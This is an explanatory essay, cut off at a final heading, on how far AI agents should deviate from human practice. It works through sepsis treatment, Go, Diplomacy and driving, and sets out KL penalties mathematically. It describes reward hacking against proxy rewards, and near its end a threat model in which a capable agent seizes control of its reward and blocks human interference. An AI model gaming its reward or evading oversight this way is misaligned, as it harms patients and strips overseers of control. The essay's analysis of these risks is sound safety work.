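# How far AI agents should deviate from demonstrated human practice

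## What does it mean for an agent to stay close to human practice?

An AI agent that works in a field with established human practice can act as people in that field do, or it can depart from their practice where that promises better results. The engineers who train such agents and the institutions that use them have to decide how far to let them depart. People in medicine have argued over much the same question about doctors for decades. Sepsis is a good example because doctors and AI researchers have both proposed departures from the usual treatment.

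Suppose a 70-kilogram patient arrives at an emergency department with an infection and dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors give a litre of intravenous fluid, but the pressure stays low. Nearly all doctors would now give more fluid. An AI agent instead recommends stopping the fluid and immediately starting a drug that raises blood pressure.

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. In septic shock, its deadliest form, blood pressure stays too low even after fluids. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Norepinephrine is the usual first choice.

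Doctors have traditionally given fluid before vasopressors, and some evidence supports that order. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional sequence, in which doctors set a target for blood pressure, give fluid until it brings no further improvement, and only then turn to vasopressors. The current international guideline, by Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, keeps that order. It suggests at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or 2.1 litres for this patient, and then vasopressors if the pressure is still low. Both suggestions are "conditional", meaning that most patients should get the treatment but doctors should weigh the circumstances, and the panel rated the evidence for them as low and very low in certainty. In practice, most clinicians give about 2 to 3 litres before they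 start a vasopressor, according to *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*. So the agent's advice is a deviation, an action that the relevant practitioners would rarely or never take in that situation.

### Policies, demonstrations and rewards

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes it as π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. For sepsis treatment, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) divides a hospital stay into four-hour steps. The state at each step is a summary of the patient's record in 20 variables, including heart rate, blood pressure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.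 The action is one of 25 combinations of five vasopressor levels and five fluid levels. Doctors also have a policy in this sense, though nobody wrote it down. It is the share of patients in a given state who received each combination.

Imitation learning trains an agent to predict and reproduce the actions in demonstrations, which are records of what people did in given situations. Pei and colleagues do this with a language model that takes the patient's measurements as text and assigns a probability to every combination. At this stage, training raises the probability of the combination the doctor chose, whether or not the patient lived.

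Reinforcement learning (RL) takes outcomes into account by training an agent to choose actions that earn a high score, called the reward. In sepsis treatment, the reward usually comes at the end of the patient's stay. The records contain it only for the treatment the patient received, so nobody can look up what would have happened to the same patient on less fluid.

The reward is also rarely what the designers care about. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual formal setup, in which designers want the policy to maximise a true reward they have no access to, so they train it on a measurable proxy reward instead. Suppose that engineers reward a sepsis agent for bringing blood pressure up to target within six hours. Vasopressors do that quickly by narrowing the blood vessels. But Hamadtalla, Mohammed and colleagues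 (2026) point out in *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* that if the patient has too little fluid in the circulation, this may raise the pressure while worsening blood flow through the tissues. An agent could then score very well and harm the patient. Survival is a better reward, although it too leaves out things that matter to patients, such as the condition they survive in.

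Engineers commonly train a policy to imitate human behaviour, then train it further on reward while keeping it close to that fixed starting point, called the reference policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for keeping it close, which is that an agent that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the errors in that reward. The usual method is a KL penalty, a deduction from reward that grows with the agent's distance from the reference policy.

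The support of a set of demonstrations is the set of situation and action pairs that they cover well enough to learn from. A rare action can still lie within the support if the records are large. If doctors chose a treatment 1% of the time, 100,000 comparable decisions would include about 1,000 cases to study, but 500 would include only about five, and an estimate of how the treatment works in such patients would be mostly guesswork. Closeness to human practice and coverage by the records therefore tend to go together, but not always. Pei and colleagues note that although their system's candidate treatments all come from a model of clinicians' choices, this does not guarantee that the records cover every treatment it selects.

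### Measuring the distance

The standard measure of how far one policy lies from another is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a single decision, with π the agent's policy and β the policy it is compared with, the formula is

KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(a) · ln [ π(a) / β(a) ]

where the sum runs over all the actions a. For each action, take the ratio of the agent's probability to the other policy's probability, take the natural logarithm, and weight the result by how often the agent chooses that action. The unit is the nat. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart.

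Suppose, using invented numbers, that doctors treating the emergency department patient in this state choose treatment A (more fluid) 90% of the time, treatment B (more fluid and a vasopressor) 9% of the time, and treatment C (a vasopressor and no more fluid) 1% of the time. They never choose treatment D, some other drug. For an agent that always makes the same choice in this state, the formula reduces to log(1/p), where p is the probability that doctors make that choice.

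| The agent always picks | Doctors pick it | Calculation | Distance from doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | ln (1 / 0.90) | 0.11 nats |
| B | 9% | ln (1 / 0.09) | 2.41 nats |
| C | 1% | ln (1 / 0.01) | 4.61 nats |
| D | never | ln (1 / 0) | infinite |

The agent in the example recommends C, so its KL divergence from the doctors is 4.61 nats. For an agent that tossed a fair coin between A and C, it would be 1.66 nats. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) interprets these figures in terms of an observer who sees only the actions and tries to tell which of the two policies produced them. If the agent is acting, the KL divergence is how much evidence of that the observer can expect to get. Seeing treatment C gives the observer a fair hint that no ordinary doctor chose it, while seeing treatment D makes the observer certain.

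Distances add up over a series of decisions, so a limit in nats means little unless we know how many decisions it covers. If the doctors' percentages stayed the same at every four-hour step, an agent that always chose C would be 4.61 nats away after one step and about 27.6 after a day.

The distance also depends on the order of the two policies. An agent that always picks B is 2.41 nats from the doctors when measured from the agent's side. Measured from the doctors' side, with their policy in the place of π, the distance is infinite, because doctors often choose A and the agent never does. The order matters in practice because the reference policy is usually a model of the doctors, not the doctors themselves. Cohen and colleagues call the people whose behaviour one relies on the trusted policy, and the model of them the base policy. Imitation can make the distance from the trusted policy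 to the base policy small, but it does not ensure a small distance from the agent to the people, which is the direction that matters for safety. If the imitation model has seen a limited number of patients, it might give treatment D a probability of 0.1% where real doctors would never use it. An agent that copies this model exactly is 0 nats from its reference policy and infinitely far from the doctors. An agent that always gives D is only 6.91 nats from the reference policy.

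*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports the measure for a sepsis treatment policy built from MIMIC-III, a large database of intensive-care records. It also reports two simpler numbers, how often the policy's choice matches the clinician's and what probability the policy gave to the clinician's action. All three measure how far the policy is from what clinicians did, not whether the clinicians were right.

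### Common practice and endorsed practice

"Standard practice" can mean several things, as the philosopher Jake Earl shows in *Innovative Practice, Clinical Research, and the Ethical Advancement of Medicine* while discussing the Belmont Report, an influential American statement of research ethics. The standard may be that of one doctor, one hospital, a country or the whole profession. It may be what doctors most often do, or what the law, a professional society or morality requires. Earl settles on an "idealized expert-consensus standard", which consists of the treatments that a varied group of fair-minded expert clinicians would jointly endorse if they had enough time and looked impartially at all the evidence now available. The group is hypothetical, and its standard serves to judge real guidelines, which can overlook evidence, reflect their writers' financial interests or contradict one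 another. For example, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests giving sepsis patients at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight at the start, while the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine suggests up to 30.

On Earl's account, a treatment can be widespread yet contrary to this standard, or unusual yet consistent with it. Earl illustrates the second case with a surgeon who insists on doing a certain operation in the afternoon when all her colleagues do it in the morning. She departs from the local norm without going against good medicine.

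A more serious example comes from sepsis care. Doctors traditionally gave vasopressors only through a central venous catheter, which runs into a large vein, because the drugs can kill tissue if they leak from a small one. Placing the catheter takes time, and the patient's blood pressure stays low meanwhile. Prescott and colleagues now suggest starting the drugs through an ordinary peripheral line instead of waiting. The panel's suggestion was once a rare practice, and a doctor who still waits out of habit is following the old majority against current advice. The evidence is thin (very low certainty again, with complications in roughly 6% of patients across seven studies), and the old caution may well have been reasonable given what doctors knew at the time. But an agent trained on old enough records would learn to wait, and it would score well on the KL measure despite going against current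 advice.

SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* distinguish what panel members do from what the panel recommends. Where evidence is too weak for a recommendation, the guidelines sometimes report what members do "in our practice" and state that this is not an endorsement. For example, 69% of panellists never or almost never use methylene blue, a possible rescue drug for shock that resists other treatment, but the panel found the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against it.

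Following the records closely can also lead a model to treat patients badly even when the recorded doctors acted well. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, compared two sepsis models on MIMIC-III. One matched clinicians' doses far more closely, with a mean squared error of 0.0098 against 0.0742. They then raised the lactate values in the patients' data step by step, keeping everything else fixed. Higher lactate is a sign of worsening shock and should, under the guidelines, prompt more treatment. The model that matched clinicians less closely increased treatment by about 10%, while the closer match cut it by about 15% at moderate to high lactate, with a partial recovery at the extreme. Ren and Liao attribute the cut to doctors deliberately withdrawing treatment from many of the sickest patients in the records,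 who had moved to comfort care. This explanation is plausible but hard to check directly, because the records do not label such patients. If it is correct, the doctors acted properly, but the model would also withdraw support from patients whom everyone was still trying to save.

The agent's advice in the emergency department is far from common practice, but how far it is from Earl's standard is much less clear, because Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) have since tested almost exactly this choice. ARISE FLUIDS randomised 1,000 patients in septic shock whose blood pressure was still low after at least a litre of fluid. One group stopped resuscitation fluid and began vasopressors at once, with small amounts of fluid allowed if needed, while the other had more fluid first. Over the next day, the early-vasopressor group received about 1.1 litres less fluid. Both groups spent a median of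 76 of the following 90 days alive and out of hospital, and the confidence interval for the difference extended no more than 2.7 days either way. Fluid on the lungs occurred in 0.6% of the early-vasopressor group and 5.0% of the other group.

The trial appeared after the guideline and has not settled the debate. Hamadtalla and colleagues, who reviewed it with ten other studies, still favour fluid first for most patients, with early vasopressors for unstable cases. Earl allows for such disagreement by making the standard an either/or when the imagined experts could not agree on one best treatment. More fluid and an early vasopressor both look defensible, based on ARISE FLUIDS, for a patient who has already had a litre. The trial does not support an agent withholding fluid from the outset.

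### The trade-off

In practice, engineers can measure only the distance between an agent's behavior and what people did, because demonstrations record that and there is no data on what an ideal panel would decide. Keeping an agent close to human practice therefore nearly always means keeping it close to what is common, including both good and bad habits.

That still makes the agent a good deal safer. As Cohen and colleagues put it, a very bad outcome that is unlikely under the reference policy stays very unlikely under an agent held near it, whatever flaws the reward has. They also grant that the method limits what RL can achieve, because it rules out the policies that would score best. Pei and colleagues describe the same tension in the sepsis records. Imitating clinicians does not improve on their practice. Pursuing the best estimated outcome can, but it leads the agent toward treatments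 that doctors rarely gave to similar patients, where the estimates are least reliable.

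## What is gained and lost by copying people?

The best-known case for departing from human practice comes from the board game Go. The AI company DeepMind trained a neural network for its program AlphaGo, first to predict human experts' moves and then to improve through reinforcement learning. A search procedure used the network to look ahead along promising sequences of moves. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

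In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the program started from random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. At each turn, looking ahead produced better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training then pushed the network towards those moves, which improved the next round of looking ahead. The trained program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

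That score overstates what DeepMind gained by dropping human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Two of the design changes were worth about 600 Elo points each, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning three games in four. A fairer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm and design but also learned from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 games to 11. DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design purely to predict human moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within its first day of training.

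AlphaGo Master started from human examples and won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals, so a program that starts this way can go far beyond human play unless something holds it at that level. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of the corner sequences that professionals play, but eventually played previously unknown variations more often.

### The argument from experience

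In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) extend this argument from games to AI in general. They think imitation can bring an agent to a competent human level in many fields but probably not beyond it, because records of what people already know don't contain new theorems or treatments. They make a similar objection to rewards based on expert opinion. If an expert scores a proposed treatment before anyone has tried it, the agent can never discover a treatment that experts underrate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened after the agent acted.

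Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it proved theorems very differently from human mathematicians.

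Silver and Sutton also point out that an agent that imitates people copies the errors of their time. An agent trained on expert reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have been limited to Newton's mechanics. People got past those ideas by running experiments. The same is true in medicine, where some standard treatments turn out not to work.

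### Why Go and mathematics are special

Departing from human practice is safe in Go and formal mathematics because the results are easy to check reliably. The rules of Go determine who won. A proof checker goes through every step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step does not follow, however persuasive it looks. These checks work even if nobody understands why the agent made a strange move or took a strange route. Failed attempts also do no harm beyond using computer time. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself, and millions of those must have contained terrible moves.

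A hospital has no such check, and a failed attempt there can kill someone. The outcome of a sepsis treatment may take weeks to appear, and even then it is weak evidence of whether the treatment was right, since some patients die after excellent care and others survive poor care. To judge a treatment, doctors have to compare large groups of patients. Suppose a new treatment would cut deaths from 20% to 18%, which would be a major advance. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to detect it reliably. ARISE FLUIDS, the trial of early vasopressors, had 1,000 patients in total.

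Silver and Sutton suggest that a health assistant could learn from signals such as resting heart rate, sleep and activity, with the user's feedback correcting the reward when it goes wrong. That seems reasonable for fitness advice, where mistakes are mostly small and reversible, but much less convincing for intensive care. A drug that slows the heart improves resting heart rate even if the patient is no healthier, and a patient who dies can't give the feedback needed to correct the reward. Silver and Sutton accept that new drugs will still need real-world trials, which "cannot be completed overnight", and that this might slow AI's improvement. They also acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

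In Go and mathematics, agents have found better methods than people have, but this does not show that anyone could tell better methods from worse ones in a field where testing them is slow, noisy and dangerous.

### Where success depends on other people

In some fields, an agent that ignores human practice does badly even by its own measure of success. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop. Cars that had learned only from each other might settle on a good rule for who goes first, but it would be useless, or worse, if human drivers followed a different one.

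Researchers have studied this problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and can hardly win without allies. An agent called DORA, which learned entirely by playing against itself, was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but played poorly with people in the full version. More computing power would not necessarily have helped, because there are many workable conventions for cooperating and nothing in self-play leads an agent to the ones people use.

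Jacob and colleagues' solution, called piKL, plans ahead for a high score but subtracts a KL penalty for straying from a model of human play. In its simplest form, the resulting policy is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ )

where τ(a) is the probability that a human player would choose action a, Q(a) is the score the planner expects from it, and λ sets how strongly the human model counts. Suppose people in some position support their neighbour 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, and the planner expects attacking to score 0.1 more. With λ at 1, the agent attacks 11% of the time, almost as rarely as people do. With λ at 0.1 it attacks 23% of the time, and with λ at 0.01 it nearly always attacks.

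Jacob and colleagues tested a planning program on Diplomacy without conversation, using a setting, λ, that controls how closely the program keeps to human play. With λ at 0.1, it predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation while scoring 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, a much looser tie, it still scored about 5% better than planning with no tie to human play. In Go, by contrast, human data held the program back.

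In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues then used the method throughout training. They tested the resulting agents against 62 people over 200 games, each with one agent and six humans. Their two agents averaged 27% and 26% of the points, compared with 13% for DORA and about 14% for an equal share. A third agent, trained only to play the best reply to a model of human players, averaged 23%. With 50 games per agent, that is too close to the top two to tell which is better.

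Starting from human play was not enough here. A DORA-style agent that started with human data and then trained freely drifted away from human conventions and scored 15% against a mixed group of other agents. The two agents that stayed tied to human play throughout training scored 28% and 29%. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses a fixed human model for the same reason in Hanabi, a cooperative card game.

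Cicero, an agent from Meta, played Diplomacy while conversing with the other players. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report entering it in 40 online games in 2022 without telling the other players during play that it was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. Its language model had learned from human players' messages, but a separate planner chose the moves, and the messages had to fit the plan.

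Both Cicero and the earlier Diplomacy agents were tied more closely to human play when predicting other players than when choosing their own moves. Human data was mostly useful for predicting what people would do and expect, and the agents could then depart from human habits when a better move was available. Something similar may hold in a hospital. If nurses expect a vasopressor order to come with a particular monitoring plan, an agent that orders the drug in an unfamiliar way could cause errors even if the drug is the right choice. But that risk is a stronger reason for the agent to learn how the ward works than for it to choose the usual drug.

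### Simulated drivers

The same approach has worked for driving, at least in simulation. Engineers test self-driving cars in simulated traffic, which is only useful if the other simulated drivers behave like people. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) trained such drivers alongside copies of themselves. The reward penalised collisions and leaving the road, and a KL penalty kept the drivers' behaviour close to that of a larger model trained on recorded human driving. The larger model could see the whole scene, while each simulated driver saw only its surroundings.

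On a standard benchmark of realism, these drivers scored 0.741, against 0.710 for drivers trained the same way without any human model. The distance between their simulated paths and the recorded ones was also about two-thirds smaller. The best pure imitation model was more realistic, at 0.766, but the anchored drivers had fewer collisions, left the road less often, and ran about ten times faster, with a fiftieth of the parameters. They could also outperform the model that guided them. When Chang and colleagues used a poor human model that scored only 0.636, the drivers trained with it still reached 0.732.

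Chang and colleagues also found a flaw in the benchmark that comes from judging agents by how closely they match records. In one case, the recorded driver turned into a car park, and the simulated driver lost points for continuing safely along the road. Where sensor errors made a recorded car appear to hit something, the benchmark gave higher scores to simulated cars that repeated the collision.

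### How copying goes wrong

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains the appeal of an agent that only copies people. If it does what its user would do, it will not plan to take over the world unless the user would. Christiano considers this idea more sensible than it first appears, partly because people could use other AI tools to demonstrate tasks that are too hard for them alone. But he argues that it is seriously flawed because machines usually cannot copy people exactly, and the closest copy they can manage may be a bad one.

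His example is a robot learning to stack blocks. The human demonstrator succeeds 95% of the time, taking about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also knock the pile over in a way that looks just like the human's failures.

If engineers train the robot to be as close to the human as possible in KL divergence, the closest match is a robot that always fails, even though the human nearly always succeeds. The human never stacks blocks in 10 seconds, so a robot that ever does so is infinitely far from the human, like the agent in the earlier example that gave a drug no doctor used. The human fails 5% of the time, so a robot that always fails is only ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, away. Measuring the divergence in the other direction, from the human to the robot, does not help. The robot can never stack in 3 seconds, as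 the human does, so every option is infinitely far away.

The designers want the robot to succeed slowly, which the human never demonstrated. To get this, they need some measure of what the human was trying to do, such as a score from a person who watches the robot. Christiano considers this the sensible response, but it reintroduces a reward whose flaws the agent may exploit.

A sepsis agent can face the same problem because it has less information than the doctors it copies. Suppose two patients have identical records, but a doctor at the bedside can see that one is dehydrated and the other has fluid on the lungs. The doctor gives the first patient a lot of fluid and the second none. An agent trained to minimize its average dosing error will give both a medium amount, which is too little for the first patient and too much for the second.

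### How small errors add up

Even an agent that copies people well can get steadily worse over a long series of decisions. The demonstrations show what people did in the situations they reached. When the agent makes a slightly unusual choice, it can end up in a situation where it has fewer examples to learn from and is more likely to make another mistake. For instance, a medical agent that gives a little too much fluid at each step will soon be treating a patient with more fluid in their body than almost any in the records.

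If the agent has a 2% chance of a mistake at each four-hour step and always recovers immediately, it will make an average of 0.6 bad decisions over the 30 steps of a five-day stay, and 1.2 over ten days. If it never recovers from its first mistake, so that every later decision is also bad, the averages rise to 7.7 and 25.6. Doubling the stay then more than triples the number of bad decisions. Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes.

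Cicero's designers saw a version of this problem in conversation. If the language model sent one short or incoherent message, it became more likely to send others, because it was now imitating its own previous messages as well as human ones. The driving results also fit this explanation. Chang and colleagues tested two imitation models of the same design. The one trained only on recordings had a collision rate of 0.17, while the one trained further on situations that its own driving led to had a rate of 0.06. This further training is easy to do in a traffic simulator. It would be much harder for sepsis, where the effects of an agent's own unusual doses can be seen only by giving them to someone or by trusting a model of how patients respond.

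### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

How much an agent loses by staying close to what people do depends partly on what reinforcement learning does to it, and researchers disagree about what it does to language models. Some think it creates new abilities. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in a passage that Silver and Sutton quote, wrote that a model given the right incentives "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". Others think it mostly sharpens abilities that the base model (the language model before reinforcement learning) already had.

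The argument for sharpening is that a model has to produce a good answer before it can be rewarded for it, so reinforcement learning can only build on answers the model sometimes gives already. Suppose a base model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60%. The trained model looks far more capable on a single attempt, but the base model would have an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. A fair test of new ability is therefore whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model can't when both get many attempts.

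On the other side, AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, so it had no human skill to sharpen. It improved in small steps, each of which made the next easier to find. A language model could in principle go just as far if its training ran long enough and something reliable checked its answers. It might then give answers that the base model would produce only once in a billion attempts. Such rare successes are weak evidence that the base model already "had" those answers, since a program that types at random could produce them too. It makes more sense to treat whether training adds new abilities as a question of degree, and the answer probably varies with the length of the training and the difficulty of the problems.

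An agent that goes from giving an answer 2% of the time to giving it every time moves 3.9 nats from the base model. If the base model gives the answer only once in a billion attempts, the distance is 20.7 nats. If most of the benefit comes from sharpening, a fairly tight limit on this distance sacrifices little of it, and a sepsis agent could improve on average care by choosing more reliably among treatments that doctors already use. A tight limit would sacrifice much more if the best treatment is one that doctors almost never give.

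## How does a KL penalty hold an agent near human behaviour, and when does it fail?

A KL penalty puts a price on distance from the reference policy, so the agent departs only where the extra reward covers the cost. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(a) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(a) is the proxy reward for action a, π_ref is the reference policy, and β is the price in reward per nat. For a single decision this has an exact solution, which *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, writes as

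π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp( r(a) / β ) / Z

The formula multiplies each action's probability under the reference policy by exp(reward/β), then divides each result by their total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The Diplomacy agents described earlier used the same formula, with a model of human players as the reference.

The emergency department patient can again receive treatment A (more fluid), B (more fluid and a vasopressor) or C (a vasopressor and no more fluid). In this example, the proxy reward is 0.5 for A, 0.6 for B and 1.0 for C. The 1.0 is a mistake, because C is no better than A for this patient.

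| | Doctors | Proxy reward | Agent, β = 0.5 | Agent, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 90% | 0.5 | 86.8% | 34.2% |
| Treatment B | 9% | 0.6 | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| Treatment C | 1% | 1.0 | 2.6% | 56.5% |
| Distance from doctors | | | 0.01 nats | 1.95 nats |

The scoring mistake has little effect under the stronger penalty, but under the weaker one most patients get the wrongly scored treatment. The agent never chooses treatment D, whatever its reward, because the reward only multiplies the probability that doctors choose it, which is zero.

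C overtakes A when its reward exceeds A's by more than β · ln(90), or about 4.5β. The difference here is 0.5, so C overtakes A once β drops below about 0.11. Rarity gives limited protection because the required advantage grows only logarithmically. If C were ten times rarer, it would need only another 2.3β of reward to overtake A, which is 0.23 at the weaker setting.

A β of 0.5 would hold the agent back from C just as strongly if the 1.0 were correct and C really were that much better. Designers have to set β without knowing which unusual actions have rewards that are too high.

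### Over-optimised rewards

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of the true reward and trained proxy reward models on its labels. They then trained language models against the proxies and tracked both scores as the KL divergence grew. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

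The gold score follows the curve d · (a − b · ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and the constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. With invented values of 1 for a and 0.5 for b, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats and falls back to its starting value at about 55 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit.

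Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty and found that it raised the proxy score at any given distance without measurably raising the gold score. In their experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found something similar with a newer model. Penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 all left about the same amount of reward hacking, in which the training judge gave high scores to answers that a stronger judge rated poorly.

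The penalty can still help. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small models to write summaries. With a very weak penalty (β = 0.001), the gold score collapsed even when they added their own safeguard, but the safeguard worked well at 0.005 and 0.01. Without the safeguard, a penalty of 0.01 was not enough. The gold score peaked at a KL divergence of around 100 nats, summed over all the words of a summary, then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Meanwhile, the proxy's accuracy on the model's own answers dropped towards 50%, which is chance. The proxy had been trained on the starting model's answers, and the model by then wrote different ones.

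### Rare errors of enormous size

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the reward contains errors, whether a small KL divergence guarantees a good result depends on how common very large errors are. The chance of an extreme error shrinks at least exponentially with its size if the errors are light-tailed, as in a bell curve, and more slowly if they are heavy-tailed.

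For example, an agent could behave like its reference policy almost all the time but do something that triggers a huge error in its favour just often enough to raise its average reward by about 10. Under the reference policy, the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case below and exp(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Size of error | How often the agent triggers it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
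|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 time in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 time in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

If the errors in the reward have light tails, the agent has to diverge from the reference policy by about 10 nats to get the reward, whatever method it uses. With heavy tails, it can get the same reward with almost no divergence by seeking ever larger and rarer errors. Its reward can then grow without limit while its real performance is no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

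They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough can raise true quality to any level. They doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality, but the two open reward models they examined looked light-tailed. When they searched for text that one of the models overrated, their best example was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03.

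A reward with fixed limits rules out this failure. If a sepsis agent scores 1 when the patient survives and 0 otherwise, no single error can be larger than 1. But fixed limits don't help with ordinary mistakes like those in the treatment example, where all the rewards were between 0 and 1.

Later work has looked for a better penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, which is related to KL but gives more weight to actions whose probability the agent has multiplied many times over. One common version (order 2) gives 11.5 nats for the table's heavy-tailed errors of 1,000 and 18.4 for those of 1,000,000, so the penalty grows as the agent pursues rarer errors. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors, limiting this divergence also limits how far the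 reward can inflate. In their experiments, the Rényi penalty kept proxy and gold rewards in closer agreement than KL did.

Pushing the proxy higher can also make the true result worse, instead of just wasting the agent's effort. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), this happens if the errors have a heavy enough tail compared with the true goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests that in some such cases it is safer to aim for a good score than for the best possible one.

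### When the reference is only a model of people

So far the reference policy has matched the doctors exactly. But a model trained to imitate them might assign treatment D a probability of 0.1%, as in the earlier example. If D has a mistaken proxy reward of 1.0, an agent with β = 0.1 will give it to about 5% of patients, although no doctor would use it.

More records help in familiar situations, where a model trained on millions of patients will give D a tiny probability. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about unfamiliar situations. It concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that might be producing the doctors' decisions. The imitator starts by giving shorter programs more weight, then shifts weight towards those that predict the records best. No real computer could run this imitator, but it is a standard model of very careful, open-minded prediction.

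An event that appears nowhere in the records, such as the hospital's first patient with a newly discovered infection, illustrates the proof.

1. Pick any program that has predicted the doctors well so far. Now write a variant that behaves identically until the new infection arrives, and from then on does whatever earns a near-maximal proxy reward.
2. Both programs made the same predictions about every past patient, so the records cannot favour either of them.
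3. The only thing that counts against the variant is its extra length. It needs code to recognise the event, to calculate the reward and to search for a high-scoring policy. If that took 20 extra bits (an unrealistically small number, chosen for illustration), the variant would have about a millionth of the original's weight.
4. The same is true of every program the imitator considers. So when the new infection arrives, the imitator still gives at least about a one-in-a-million chance to the doctors all switching to the reward-maximising policy.
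5. An agent that follows that policy is therefore at most ln(2²⁰), or 13.9 nats, from the imitator. This is the total for all its later decisions, however many there are.

Over the 60 four-hour steps of a ten-day stay, 13.9 nats comes to 0.23 nats per decision, which looks like a modest departure. According to the theorem, after any unprecedented event, some policy earns near-maximal reward while its total distance from the imitator depends mainly on the length of a description of the event and the reward, regardless of how the real doctors would have behaved.

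More records of human behaviour barely help, because simple new events become rarer but never run out. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new thing to happen to you in the past month with the simplest in your second month of life. The recent one is more complex, but not by much considering the years in between. They prove that the complexity of the simplest new event grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. Makers of self-driving cars face a practical version of this problem, since new road conditions keep turning up despite enormous datasets.

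The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy exists within the limit, but not that training would find it. The result is alarming only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think it often would be for a very capable agent, because such an agent might get the most reward by taking control of its own reward and preventing people from interfering.

Replacing the KL penalty with a limit on total variation distance can make things worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 5 percentage points, the agent could raise the probability of the treatment with the highest proxy reward by 5 points, even if that treatment was D and the reference policy matched the doctors perfectly. The KL penalty at least keeps a treatment's probability at zero if the reference policy rules it out.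 Cohen and colleagues would keep the KL penalty but use an imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure.

### The teacher who said nothing

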